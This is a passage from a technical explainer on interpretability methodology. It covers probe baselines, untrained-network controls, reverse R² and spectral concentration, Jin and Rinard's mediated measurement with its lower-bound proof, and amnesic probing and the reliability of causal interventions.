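2. The network's d features are a random sample of these. Applying the same coefficients to the sample gives a linear readout.
3. A sample average is right on average, and its variance is at most K²R²/d. The expected error for all k latents is therefore at most kK²R²/d.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds ε is at most kK²R²/(dε). This is no more than δ when d is as large as the theorem requires.

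With two latents, K = 1, R = 2, and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives a requirement of 800 features. Halving the permitted error doubles that requirement.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with two latents. They turned the latents into 256 numbers with a fixed set of random cosine functions and passed these through a network with one hidden layer. With random weights, forward R² rose smoothly with the network's width and was close to 1 at a width of about 100. A network of the same width trained to output the latents did no better.

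Probes on wide networks can still be informative despite the theorem. The theorem shows that a good readout exists, but an experimenter has to find one from a limited number of labels, and Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks did badly when labels were scarce. The theorem also doesn't show whether real networks are wide enough for the properties that researchers care about. Experimenters have to measure this, and the answer depends on how carefully they set up the baseline.

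### How a baseline can be too low

Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a dataset of 20,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. Half are in an underwater style and half in a Western style, and both use the same latents. They ran the scenes through DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels, and trained linear probes on its 768-number summary of each image to predict the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions.

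Forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. This looks like a large effect of training, but much of it came from a setting of the probe. The probes were ridge regressions, which choose the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − w·h)² + α‖w‖²,

where y is the latent, h the vector of activations and α a penalty on large weights. If one network's activations are the same as another's but c times smaller, a probe needs weights c times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty on them is c² times larger. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones. Using α = 1 for both therefore restrained the probe on the untrained network much more.

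When the researchers chose the penalty α separately for each network by cross-validation, the trained score rose slightly to 0.91 and the untrained score doubled to 0.66. The difference fell from 0.55 to 0.25, so the fixed penalty had produced more than half of the apparent contribution of training. Their probes on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, still use the fixed penalty, which probably also exaggerates the difference there between the forward R² of 0.39 for trained DINOv3 and 0.07 for untrained DINOv3.

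#### One random draw or many

Two untrained copies of a network have different random weights, so they can get different scores. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this for networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Two random draws of the same architecture differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115 (0.857 and 0.741). The differences between trained and untrained networks were often no larger. For example, in event-related potential detection, training raised the score by 0.032 to 0.065 for five of the six models.

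*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a significance test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found regions that responded to human emotions. The test trains the same kind of probe on B untrained copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one. If m of them do, the p-value is

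p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The result is significant at the 5% level if at most four copies match the trained network.

The researchers applied this to BERT, first with probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the average of its token vectors. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the untrained copies. In part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers differed significantly from the untrained copies. Beating chance on these tasks is therefore very weak evidence of what a network learned in training, since an untrained network does it too. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, because the test could have been too weak to detect a difference, and the advantage over the untrained copies grew in the later layers.

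#### Which weights to randomise

An "untrained network" may have all its weights randomised or only some of them. If all the weights are random, the difference in probe accuracy between it and the trained network includes the effect of training the word embeddings. If the experimenter keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, as Hewitt and Liang did, the difference reflects only the training of those layers.

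*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which probes for who did what to whom in a sentence, uses a third version of this baseline. It trains the embeddings on the probing task while the layers above them stay random, then compares the result with a pretrained network whose embeddings were trained the same way. The paper calls a property *decodable* if a probe can extract it from the trained model, and *emergent* only if the model's pretrained layers do better than random ones.

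The scale of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia models at the start of training with versions whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The versions with matched weights resembled the trained models more closely on several measures.

#### Random layers also lose information

An untrained network's score can understate what was available without learning, because random layers can make information harder to read. A trained network may then score higher simply by preserving its input, and subtracting the untrained score treats that difference as something gained through learning.

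*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of named places. The probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the trained embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through a series of random layers. A network that passed the embeddings on unchanged would therefore beat the random baseline by about 0.07 without computing anything about geography. The paper reports that the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and that the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. However, to show that the trained layers added spatial information, their score should also be compared with the 0.45 from the embeddings.

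For images, the corresponding reference is the pixels. On SVG-World, a linear probe on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than probes on any of the networks that Kutluozen and colleagues tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pixel probe received 3,072 numbers and the DINOv3-B/16 probe 768. Still, the positions were easier to read before DINOv3 processed the image, so it seems odd to say that the network "learned" them. Training reduced how much of this information DINOv3 lost. It didn't do so for ResNet-50, an older image network, which scored 0.95 untrained and 0.93 trained.

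Jin and Rinard avoid comparing two networks by changing the rules behind the labels and keeping the trained network.

### When equal scores hide learning

A baseline can also mislead when the trained and untrained networks score the same, because the probe may have used different information in each to predict the labels.

Reducing the number of labels separated trained from untrained networks in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, but this doesn't always work. In the EEG study, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones for three of six models on sleep stages, three of six on emotion and two of five on imagined movements. When the researchers cut the labels to 10%, the advantage of training grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 combinations of model and task, and only two of those five showed any advantage after the cut. One difference from the 2018 experiment may be how much the networks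 had learned during training. The EEG result makes it less likely that a large probing dataset had hidden a real advantage, though it can't exclude one that a different probe would find.

Averaging over easy and hard properties can also hide learning. In an earlier test by Kutluozen and colleagues, each image showed one cartoon face described by 15 latents. An untrained DINOv3 matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85. For the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, and for eye colour, its R² was at most 0.23, while the trained network scored between 0.67 and 0.99. An experimenter who probed only for position, size and skin colour would have concluded that training made no difference.

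#### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same problem affects methods other than probing. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model write an explanation of what each feature responds to, then score how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity.

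Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so high scores aren't automatic. Features score well when they follow something consistent in the text, and random networks also have such features.

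The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed low because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared features from a trained and a randomised Pythia-70m and found only a little similarity.

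Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the spread over tokens is a rough measure of abstraction. But it distinguished networks that the standard score could not, because it measured what the features responded to rather than how easy they were to explain.

### Three tests beyond forward decoding

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that do something similar for linear probes. They distinguish two kinds of representation, both of which can give a forward R² close to 1. In a *linear world model*, the representation is a linear function of the latents, apart from a small remainder, so the latents account for most of its variance. In the other, the latents are linearly readable but make up a small part of a much larger set of non-linear features.

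#### Reverse predictivity

The first test runs the regression backwards and predicts the representation from the latents. *Reverse R²* is the share of the representation's variance that this explains:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained by the latents) / (total variance).

Suppose a representation has 100 numbers, all with the same variance. Two of them are the latents and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A linear probe can read the latents perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but the latents explain only 2% of the representation's variance, so reverse R² is 0.02.

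Even perfectly represented latents may have a low reverse R², because a linear function of r latents can fill at most r directions of the representation. To find the highest possible value, the experimenter computes the principal components of the representation, which are its directions of greatest variance in descending order. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component, the *ceiling* is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

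Dividing reverse R² by C_r gives the share of the attainable variance that the latents take up.

On SVG-World, reverse R² was 0.18 for trained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.02 for the untrained version. The trained network had about nine times as much variance aligned with the positions, although its forward R² was only about 1.4 times as high with a properly tuned probe. In the underwater scenes, the trained network reached 35% of the 0.61 ceiling and the untrained network reached 5%. Five other trained image transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained versions.

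#### Spectral concentration

Reverse R² depends on how strong the latent-aligned directions are. *Spectral concentration* instead measures whether the leading directions follow the latents. It is the reverse R² of the top r principal components after each is rescaled to the same variance. This equals the average share of each component's variance that the latents explain linearly.

For the 12 positions in SVG-World, spectral concentration was 0.26 in trained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.03 in the untrained version. The measure worked less well for wide networks in the simulation. A random network with 1,024 hidden units scored 0.71 and the best trained network scored close to 1, so a fairly high value can occur without training.

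#### Transfer across visual styles

For the third test, the experimenter trains a probe on scenes in one style and tests it on scenes in the other. If the network represents position in a way that doesn't depend on style, the probe should still work.

When the probe used the average of DINOv3's patch vectors, which each represent a small square of the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the difference between the networks stayed at about 0.4. But the within-style figures again used the fixed penalty. With a tuned penalty, the difference was 0.22 within a style and 0.42 across styles, so much of the position information the probe found in the untrained network's features was tied to a single style.

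This is probably the most useful of the three tests for showing what training adds, because a probe that succeeds only within one style may depend on features specific to that style. But the results varied between models. Untrained CLIP, a model designed to match images with captions, transferred almost as well as trained CLIP (0.31 against 0.34), and untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than trained ResNet-50 (0.46 against 0.27).

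### When the tests disagree with the probe

Within the DINOv3 family, larger models gave more accurate probes but had less variance aligned with the positions. From the smallest of the three models to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger models may represent many more things, which would leave a smaller share of the variance for the positions even though a probe can read the positions more precisely.

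Reversals between trained and untrained networks are harder to interpret. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3-B/16 on three standard collections of simple images: dSprites (flat shapes), 3D Shapes (coloured objects in a room) and MPI3D (an object on a robot arm).

| Images | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
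| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the latents are easier to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one, but the trained network has a lower reverse R². The untrained networks have most of their variance in very few directions. Position, size and colour account for much of the variation in simple images, so a few dominant directions can follow the latents without any learning. Raw pixels support this explanation for 3D Shapes, where their reverse R² is 0.84. The pixels' reverse R² is only 0.21 on dSprites, so the random network itself must have concentrated its variance in directions that happen to follow the latents.

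Dividing each score by its ceiling corrects some of this. On MPI3D, the trained network reached 53% of its ceiling and the untrained one 42%, which puts the trained network ahead again. On dSprites, the ceilings were nearly equal and the untrained network stayed far ahead. CLIP didn't show the pattern, since its trained version had the higher reverse R² on both collections. The sign of the difference also sometimes depended on how the researchers coded the latents, for example whether they recorded an angle as one number or as a sine and a cosine. It stayed the same under all three codings in only four of six combinations of model and image collection.

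Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. A low score rules out only the claim that these latents dominate the representation linearly. Reverse R² and spectral concentration give little weight to features that are rarely active or have low variance, even if the network represents them precisely. They also give low scores to properties that the network stores accurately along a curved surface. The researchers suggest transfer tests and sparse autoencoders for the first case, and measures designed for curved geometry for the second.

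The simulation shows why a low reverse R² shouldn't count as evidence that a network failed to learn something. Two networks were trained to output the latents, and a linear probe recovered the latents from both with a forward R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without a penalty. Both had learned the latents equally well for the task, but the penalty caused the latents to account for almost all of the first network's variance. Models such as DINOv3 are under no comparable pressure to organise their representations around the latents an experimenter chooses to probe.

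## What is a mediated measurement, and why does it differ from raw accuracy?

Researchers can use control tasks or untrained networks to get a baseline to subtract from a probe's raw accuracy, but neither method includes a proof of what the difference measures. Jin and Rinard try to provide one by treating the probe's accuracy as an effect with several causes and asking how much of it depends on what the network learned.

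### Mediators, moderators and interventions

Their tool is the *structural causal model*, a directed graph with a rule for producing each variable from its causes. They introduce it with a model of why employees bring umbrellas to work. The weather affects the forecast, and the weather, the forecast and a late start to the morning all affect whether an employee brings an umbrella. No arrow runs from the weather to the late start, so the model assumes that rain doesn't make people late.

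The weather can affect the umbrella directly, because employees look out of the window, or through the forecast. The forecast is a *mediator* because it lies on a path from the weather to the umbrella. To find out how much depends on this path, imagine forcing the weather station to predict sun on a rainy day. This is an *intervention*, written do(forecast = sun), and it cuts the forecast off from its usual cause. Simply looking at days with sunny forecasts would not work, since most of them are sunny. The effect that runs through the forecast is

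P(umbrella | rain) − P(umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)).

Suppose 70% of employees bring an umbrella on ordinary rainy days, but only 30% do when the station wrongly predicts sun. The effect through the forecast is then 40 percentage points.

The weather doesn't cause the late start, so the late start is not a mediator, but it may be a *moderator*, a variable that changes the strength of a path. The forecast can't influence someone who rushes out without checking it, so the effect would be smaller among employees who are running late.

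### Three paths from the rules to the score

Jin and Rinard apply this to a language model trained on programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training example contains the initial grid, the final grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" and "turn left". The robot's position and direction after each intermediate action are *latent variables*, which means they help to produce the text but don't appear in it.

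A network trained only to predict text could still benefit from representing the robot's position and direction. For example, if the robot is one space short of its final position and facing it, the last action is probably "move". The probe is meant to test whether the network learns to use such regularities.

Let M be the true rules of this world, including what each action does. Now suppose "turn left" had meant "move" and "move" had meant "turn left". This change of rules could affect the probe's accuracy in three ways:

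1. **Training the network.** The same programs would lead to different final grids, so the network would train on different text and might learn different representations.
2. **Training the probe.** The robot would be in different places after each action, so the probe would learn from different labels.
3. **Testing the probe.** The correct answers on the held-out examples would also be different.

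Only the path through the network's training concerns what the network learned, but raw accuracy combines all three paths. Even if the activations contained only a list of the actions so far, a powerful enough probe could learn from its labels to work out where the robot was.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, had already suggested a way to test whether the activations only record the text. If they do, a new probe should learn a different set of rules from the activations about equally well, because a list of actions fits one interpretation of "turn left" as well as another. If a probe does better with the original rules, the network has probably organised its activations in a way that suits those rules.

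In the causal model, the probe's size, its optimiser and the amount of training data are moderators, because the rules of the world don't determine them but they affect how strongly a change of rules shows up in the score. Jin and Rinard therefore see no need to insist on a simple probe. A positive effect through the network exists if any choice of these settings reveals it.

The size of the effect still depends on the settings. A perfect probe with unlimited data could compute the labels for either set of rules from any activations that preserve the text. Both scores would then be 100%, with no difference between them, whatever the network had learned. Like the measures of usable information, this approach works because some information is easier for real probes to extract.

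### The indirect effect and its cheaper substitute

The expression acc(M₀, M₁) denotes the expected accuracy of a probe trained and tested on labels produced by rules M₁, when the network is trained on text produced by rules M₀. Raw accuracy is acc(M, M), and M′ is an alternative set of rules.

The effect of interest is the counterpart of the umbrella calculation. There, the weather stayed rainy while the forecast changed. Here, the probe's labels stay the same while the network's training changes:

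indirect effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

Measuring this directly means training the network a second time on text from a world with different rules. That would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model. Jin and Rinard instead keep the trained network and change the probe's labels:

mediated measurement = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

This requires only a second probe. To get its labels, the experimenter runs the same programs under the alternative rules and records where the robot would have been.

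An invented example shows how the two quantities differ:

| | Probe labels from M | Probe labels from M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on M | 70% | 60% |
| Network trained on M′ | 55% | 72% |

The indirect effect is the difference between the two scores in the left column, 70% and 55%, which is 15 points. The mediated measurement is the difference between the two scores in the top row, 70% and 60%, which is 10 points. The experimenter usually has only the top-row scores.

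Anything that makes both sets of labels equally easy to predict, such as short programs that leave the robot near its starting point, raises both scores in the top row. This can increase raw accuracy a great deal without changing the mediated measurement, so the two measures can rank concepts differently, as they did in the grid world.

### When the measurement is a lower bound

A large difference in the top row isn't enough, because the labels from M′ might be harder to predict. Suppose the network learned nothing about either set of rules, and any probe scored 70% on labels from M and 60% on labels from M′. The mediated measurement would be 10 percentage points even though the indirect effect was zero. One of Jin and Rinard's earlier baselines, which gave the probe more changes to track, may have had this problem.

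They now call M′ a *valid baseline* only if it meets two conditions:

- **Matched rules:** acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M). When the network and the probe share the same rules, the task is at least as easy under M′ as under M.
- **Crossed rules:** acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). When they have different rules, predicting labels from M′ is at least as easy as predicting labels from M.

The invented table satisfies both, since 72 is more than 70 and 60 is more than 55. The network that learned nothing fails both, because its score on M′ is always lower.

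The proof that the mediated measurement is a lower bound takes one step. The indirect effect subtracts acc(M′, M) from raw accuracy, whereas the mediated measurement subtracts acc(M, M′). By the crossed condition, the mediated measurement subtracts at least as much, so

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

If the mediated measurement is positive, the indirect effect must be positive too.

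Because of the matched condition, the result doesn't depend on which world counts as the real one. If M′ were the true rules and M the alternative, the indirect effect would be acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′). The matched condition requires acc(M′, M′) to be at least acc(M, M), so this reverse effect is also at least as large as the mediated measurement. In the invented table, the reverse effect is 72 − 60 = 12 points and the mediated measurement is 10.

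Jin and Rinard also claim in their published proof that the reverse effect is at least as large as the original one, but this doesn't follow from their conditions. The invented table meets both conditions, yet its original effect is 15 points and its reverse effect is 12. The error doesn't affect their main result, because the argument above establishes each lower bound separately.

#### The text must not reveal the rules

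The proof also assumes that the rules can affect the network's activations only through its training. Jin and Rinard's 2023 experiment violated this assumption because the network was reading the initial and final grids and writing its own programs while they recorded its activations. The final grid results from the true rules, so it gave the network evidence about them during probing. A probe for the alternative rules then had to work with activations that contained evidence for the true ones.

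The later experiment used randomly drawn programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the initial one, so the probing text was the same no matter which set of rules supplied the labels.

### Why lower bounds cannot rank two concepts

Jin and Rinard's result supports the claim that an effect exists. It does not support a ranking, as a further invented example shows. Suppose concept A has a mediated measurement of 5 points and concept B has one of 12. If both baselines are valid, A's indirect effect is at least 5 and B's is at least 12. But A's could be 20 and B's exactly 12:

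| Concept | acc(M, M) | acc(M, M′) | acc(M′, M) | Mediated measurement | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 50% | 5 points | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 48% | 48% | 12 points | 12 points |

To rank the concepts, the experimenter needs to know how far each measurement falls below the effect. For some choices of M′, the measurement doesn't fall below the effect. The following argument is not in Jin and Rinard's paper but uses only their definitions.

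Suppose M′ swaps the effects of "move" and "turn left", and random programs are equally likely to contain either action at every step.

1. Take a training corpus produced by M and exchange the two action names throughout. The result is a corpus that M′ would have produced with the same probability.
2. The network starts with random weights, so the names mean nothing to it in advance. Exchanging them can't make the task easier or harder on average. Therefore acc(M′, M′) = acc(M, M).
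3. Now exchange the names in the experiment behind acc(M, M′). The network trained on M becomes a network trained on M′. The labels from M′ become labels from M, because swapping twice restores the original rules. Therefore acc(M, M′) = acc(M′, M).
4. Both conditions hold as equalities, and the mediated measurement equals the indirect effect.

Jin and Rinard's main baseline is instead a three-way rotation, in which "turn right" acts as "turn left", "turn left" acts as "move", and "move" acts as "turn right". They consider it clearly valid by symmetry. Renaming shows that the matched accuracies are equal, but rotating twice gives a third set of rules instead of restoring the original, so step 3 fails and the crossed condition needs another justification. The problem is probably small in practice, because their results were nearly identical when they swapped only "move" and "turn left".

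Even an exact measurement depends on the choice of M′. When Jin and Rinard swapped "turn left" and "turn right", the mediated measurements were close to zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the labels, since in most cases the robot follows a mirror image of its original path. By the renaming argument, a probe should recover the original positions about as well from a network trained in the mirrored world as from the original network. The near-zero measurements therefore don't show that the original network learned nothing about position.

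Jin and Rinard therefore treat a positive result with one valid baseline as sufficient evidence of learning, but they don't treat a result near zero as evidence against it. An experimenter who tries many baselines should still expect a few positive results from noise. Ranking two concepts also requires their alternative rules to be comparable. If one concept's M′ resembles its M much more closely than the other's does, its effect may be smaller for that reason alone.

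### What this implies for the older controls

The same notation makes it easier to see what a control task and an untrained network measure:

| Comparison | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | acc(M, M) − acc(M, random labels) | the probe's labels |
| Untrained network | acc(M, M) − acc(untrained, M) | all of the network's training |
| Indirect effect | acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) | the rules behind the training text |
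| Mediated measurement | acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) | the probe's labels |

A control task resembles a mediated measurement in that both keep the trained network and give a second probe different labels. But assigning "drink" the random label "adverb" would not have changed the text people wrote. With random labels as M′, the network's training text is therefore the same, so acc(M′, M) equals acc(M, M) and the indirect effect is zero.

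Selectivity can nevertheless be large, as it was for the linear probe on ELMo. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because random labels don't meet the conditions for a valid baseline. Since the two training texts are the same, both conditions then require only that control accuracy be at least as high as real accuracy, so a control task can be a valid baseline only when its selectivity is zero or negative.

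The zero means that random labels don't define an alternative world in which the network would have learned something else, not that ELMo learned nothing about parts of speech. Comparing against random labels therefore can't isolate the effect of ELMo's training. Jin and Rinard say that control tasks can give biased estimates for this reason. The criticism applies to selectivity as a measure of what a network learned, not as a way to choose between probes.

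Comparing with an untrained network changes the path that matters and keeps the probe's labels the same, but it removes everything the network learned, not only what it learned about the concept. A network trained on M′ still learns how the text lays out a grid, which words name actions and how programs tend to continue. Suppose an untrained network scores 40% on the labels from M in the first invented table. Training then adds 30 points, but only 15 of them depend on whether the network trained on M or M′. The other 15 come from learning that is equally useful in either world.

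A similar problem arises when a network has been through more than one kind of training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb, which a guess would get right half the time. The probe reached 82.5% accuracy on a recurrent encoder that started with pretrained word embeddings, and 61.4% when the embeddings started at random and learned only from the inference task. Comparing the first encoder with an untrained one would have credited the inference task with information that came mainly from the pretrained embeddings.

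### The need for counterfactual text

The method requires knowing what the text would have been under different rules, and often there is no answer. In the grid world, a computer can run every program under any rules the experimenter chooses. For parts of speech, Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. The word's part of speech isn't a separate cause that someone could change while leaving the rest of English intact, so it's unclear what that text would contain.

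They show that no choice of baseline can avoid the problem. If M and M′ produce the same distribution of text, a network trained on text from M is indistinguishable from one trained on text from M′, and the indirect effect is zero. The alternative rules must therefore change the training text, even though the experimenter never has to train a network on the changed text.

The experimenter must also argue, without seeing the bottom row of the table, that the baseline is valid. This argument is possible in a synthetic language with interchangeable action names. Nobody has a complete causal model of how people produce ordinary text, and its words differ in frequency, form and typical context, so swapping two of them would rarely leave the task equally difficult. Jin and Rinard's evidence comes from a 350-million-parameter network that they trained from scratch on robot programs. Their method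 supports a stronger conclusion than a control task does, but it can be applied to far fewer concepts.

### Learning a property and using it

A positive mediated measurement shows that the rules behind the training text shaped the network's representations. It doesn't show that the network uses the latent variable to produce its output, because the causal model includes the representation's effect on the probe's accuracy but not the network's own predictions.

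Ravichander and colleagues show that these questions can have different answers. They trained one encoder only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help with the inference task, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences. Like an indirect effect, this comparison changes the network's training data while the probing task stays the same. For the recurrent encoder, probe accuracy for tense was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. With randomly initialised embeddings, the scores were lower but again close, at 63.1% and 63.8%. The probe could not have reached these scores by memorising words, because its training and test sets shared none of the relevant words.

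In a simpler experiment, they trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell well above chance whether a string contained the inserted letter, even though this information was useless for the task. Smaller networks kept less of it and performed the task equally well, so networks may retain some properties simply because they have room for them.

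#### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing properties from BERT's activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces the activation vector h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train another probe on the altered vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
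4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how much its accuracy falls.

Removing any directions could damage the predictions, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The results below are for words that BERT could see in its input, so its accuracy is high before any directions are removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, original | After random removal | After removing the property |
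|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The probe for phrase starts was more accurate than the probe for dependency labels, but removing phrase starts did not lower BERT's accuracy. Part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses, because removing it lowered accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. The evidence is much weaker for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency labels are also important, because removing 738 of the 768 available directions at random already destroyed most of BERT's accuracy.

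The result for phrase starts applies only to the final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. The result also depends on the input. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase-start information lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text and finds a similar mismatch. Probes with access to the full activation vector were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models. In Chameleon-7B, changing the activations along a single direction at layer 5 had the intended spatial effect. In BAGEL, changing them along one direction or several had no spatially selective effect at the layers the researchers targeted. The researchers therefore could not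 use near-perfect probe accuracy to determine which model would respond to the intervention, or at which layer.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends following up probes with interventions or other methods, but the interventions need testing as well.

#### How reliable are the interventions?

An intervention can fail by leaving some of the target property behind or by damaging other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both. *Completeness* is how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property. They call the degree to which it leaves other properties alone *selectivity*, which has nothing to do with selectivity on a control task. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

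reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. Every method they tested lost selectivity as it gained completeness. More complete and reliable methods had larger effects on the model's behaviour, so a small effect may be due to a poor intervention even if the model uses the property.

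In an earlier version of the paper, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) give an example with BERT. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They altered BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number and used separate *validation probes* to check how this affected the representation of each noun's number. In the final layer, the removal method from amnesic probing had a completeness of only 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78 at its most reliable setting.

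This casts some doubt on the amnesic results, but the figures don't transfer directly. Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until linear probes failed, whereas the most reliable setting stopped much earlier. Removing a property may also produce vectors unlike any the validation probes have seen. Changing the subject from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject with no number. In the same experiment, methods that replaced one value with another were much more complete.

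The comparison between linear and non-linear interventions is less settled. The earlier version found linear methods more reliable in BERT's last layers, but the published version concludes that non-linear methods are almost always more reliable. Newer methods also intervene while a model is generating text. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses gradient descent to edit a model's hidden states at several points without permanently changing its weights.

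The problem of correlated labels also affects the validation probes used to check an intervention. If most sentences in the probes' training data had two singular nouns or two plural ones, a probe for the number of "keys" could partly rely on the number of "boy". It would then show damage to "keys" whenever the intervention changed "boy". Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were statistically independent.

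## Do raw and mediated measurements disagree in practice?

Raw and mediated measurements disagreed in Jin and Rinard's grid-world experiment. When the probes had one or two hidden layers, the group of robot states with the higher raw accuracy had the lower mediated measurement of the two groups.

### How the experiment worked

Jin and Rinard trained their 350-million-parameter network on a million random programs for steering the robot. The language has five actions: "move", "turn right", "turn left", "put marker" and "pick marker". In the training text, each program comes after its initial and final grids, and each grid has 64 squares with one token per square.

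The probes received the network's hidden states and predicted three features of the robot's state after each action: its position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock. For the mediated measurement, a second probe learned from labels that followed the three-way rotation, in which "move" turns the robot right, "turn right" turns it left, and "turn left" moves it forward.

Suppose the robot starts facing north with no rocks nearby, and the program begins with "move", "turn left" and "move". The two probes then learn from these labels:

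| Action | Original rules | Alternative rules |
|---|---|---|
| "move" | one square north, facing north | at the start, facing east |
| "turn left" | one square north, facing west | one square east, facing east |
| "move" | one square north and one west, facing west | one square east, facing south |

### Bound and free states

The training programs contain 6 to 10 actions, so the network sees final grids only for programs of those lengths. Jin and Rinard call a state *bound* if the training data determines it. They call a state *free* if two sets of rules could both have produced the training data but give different results for that state. In the experiment, the states after 6 to 10 actions are bound, and the states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions are free.

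They illustrate this with a pair of strange rules. Suppose "put marker" sends the robot to a random square, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down a marker and turns it right. Running "put marker" and then "turn right" produces the same final grid as under the ordinary rules, but the robot was somewhere else in between. Someone who saw only the first and last grids could not tell which rules were in force.

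The early states are free only if an action's effect may depend on when it occurs or what came before it. If an action must have the same effect wherever it occurs, a learner could compare programs of six and seven actions to find out what the seventh does, and apply the answer to the first action.

The paper gives the training lengths as 6 to 10 in one place and 5 to 9 in another. If 5 to 9 is correct, the state after 5 actions belongs with the bound states and the state after 10 with the free ones. Two of the 15 steps would then be in the wrong group, which seems too few to produce the differences described below.

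An experimenter can train the probe on either kind of state and test it on either kind, which gives four combinations:

| Training states | Test states | Jin and Rinard's name |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Bound | deductive knowledge |
| Free | Free | inductive knowledge |
| Bound | Free | inductive bias |
| Free | Bound | deductive bias |

When a probe is trained and tested on the same kind of state, its accuracy reflects how much it can extract about that kind. Testing it on a different kind instead shows whether the learned readout still works there. Training on bound states and testing on free ones is the most interesting case for generalisation, because the network received direct evidence only about bound states. Jin and Rinard report that the network's representations generalise to new sequences of actions.

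### The reversal

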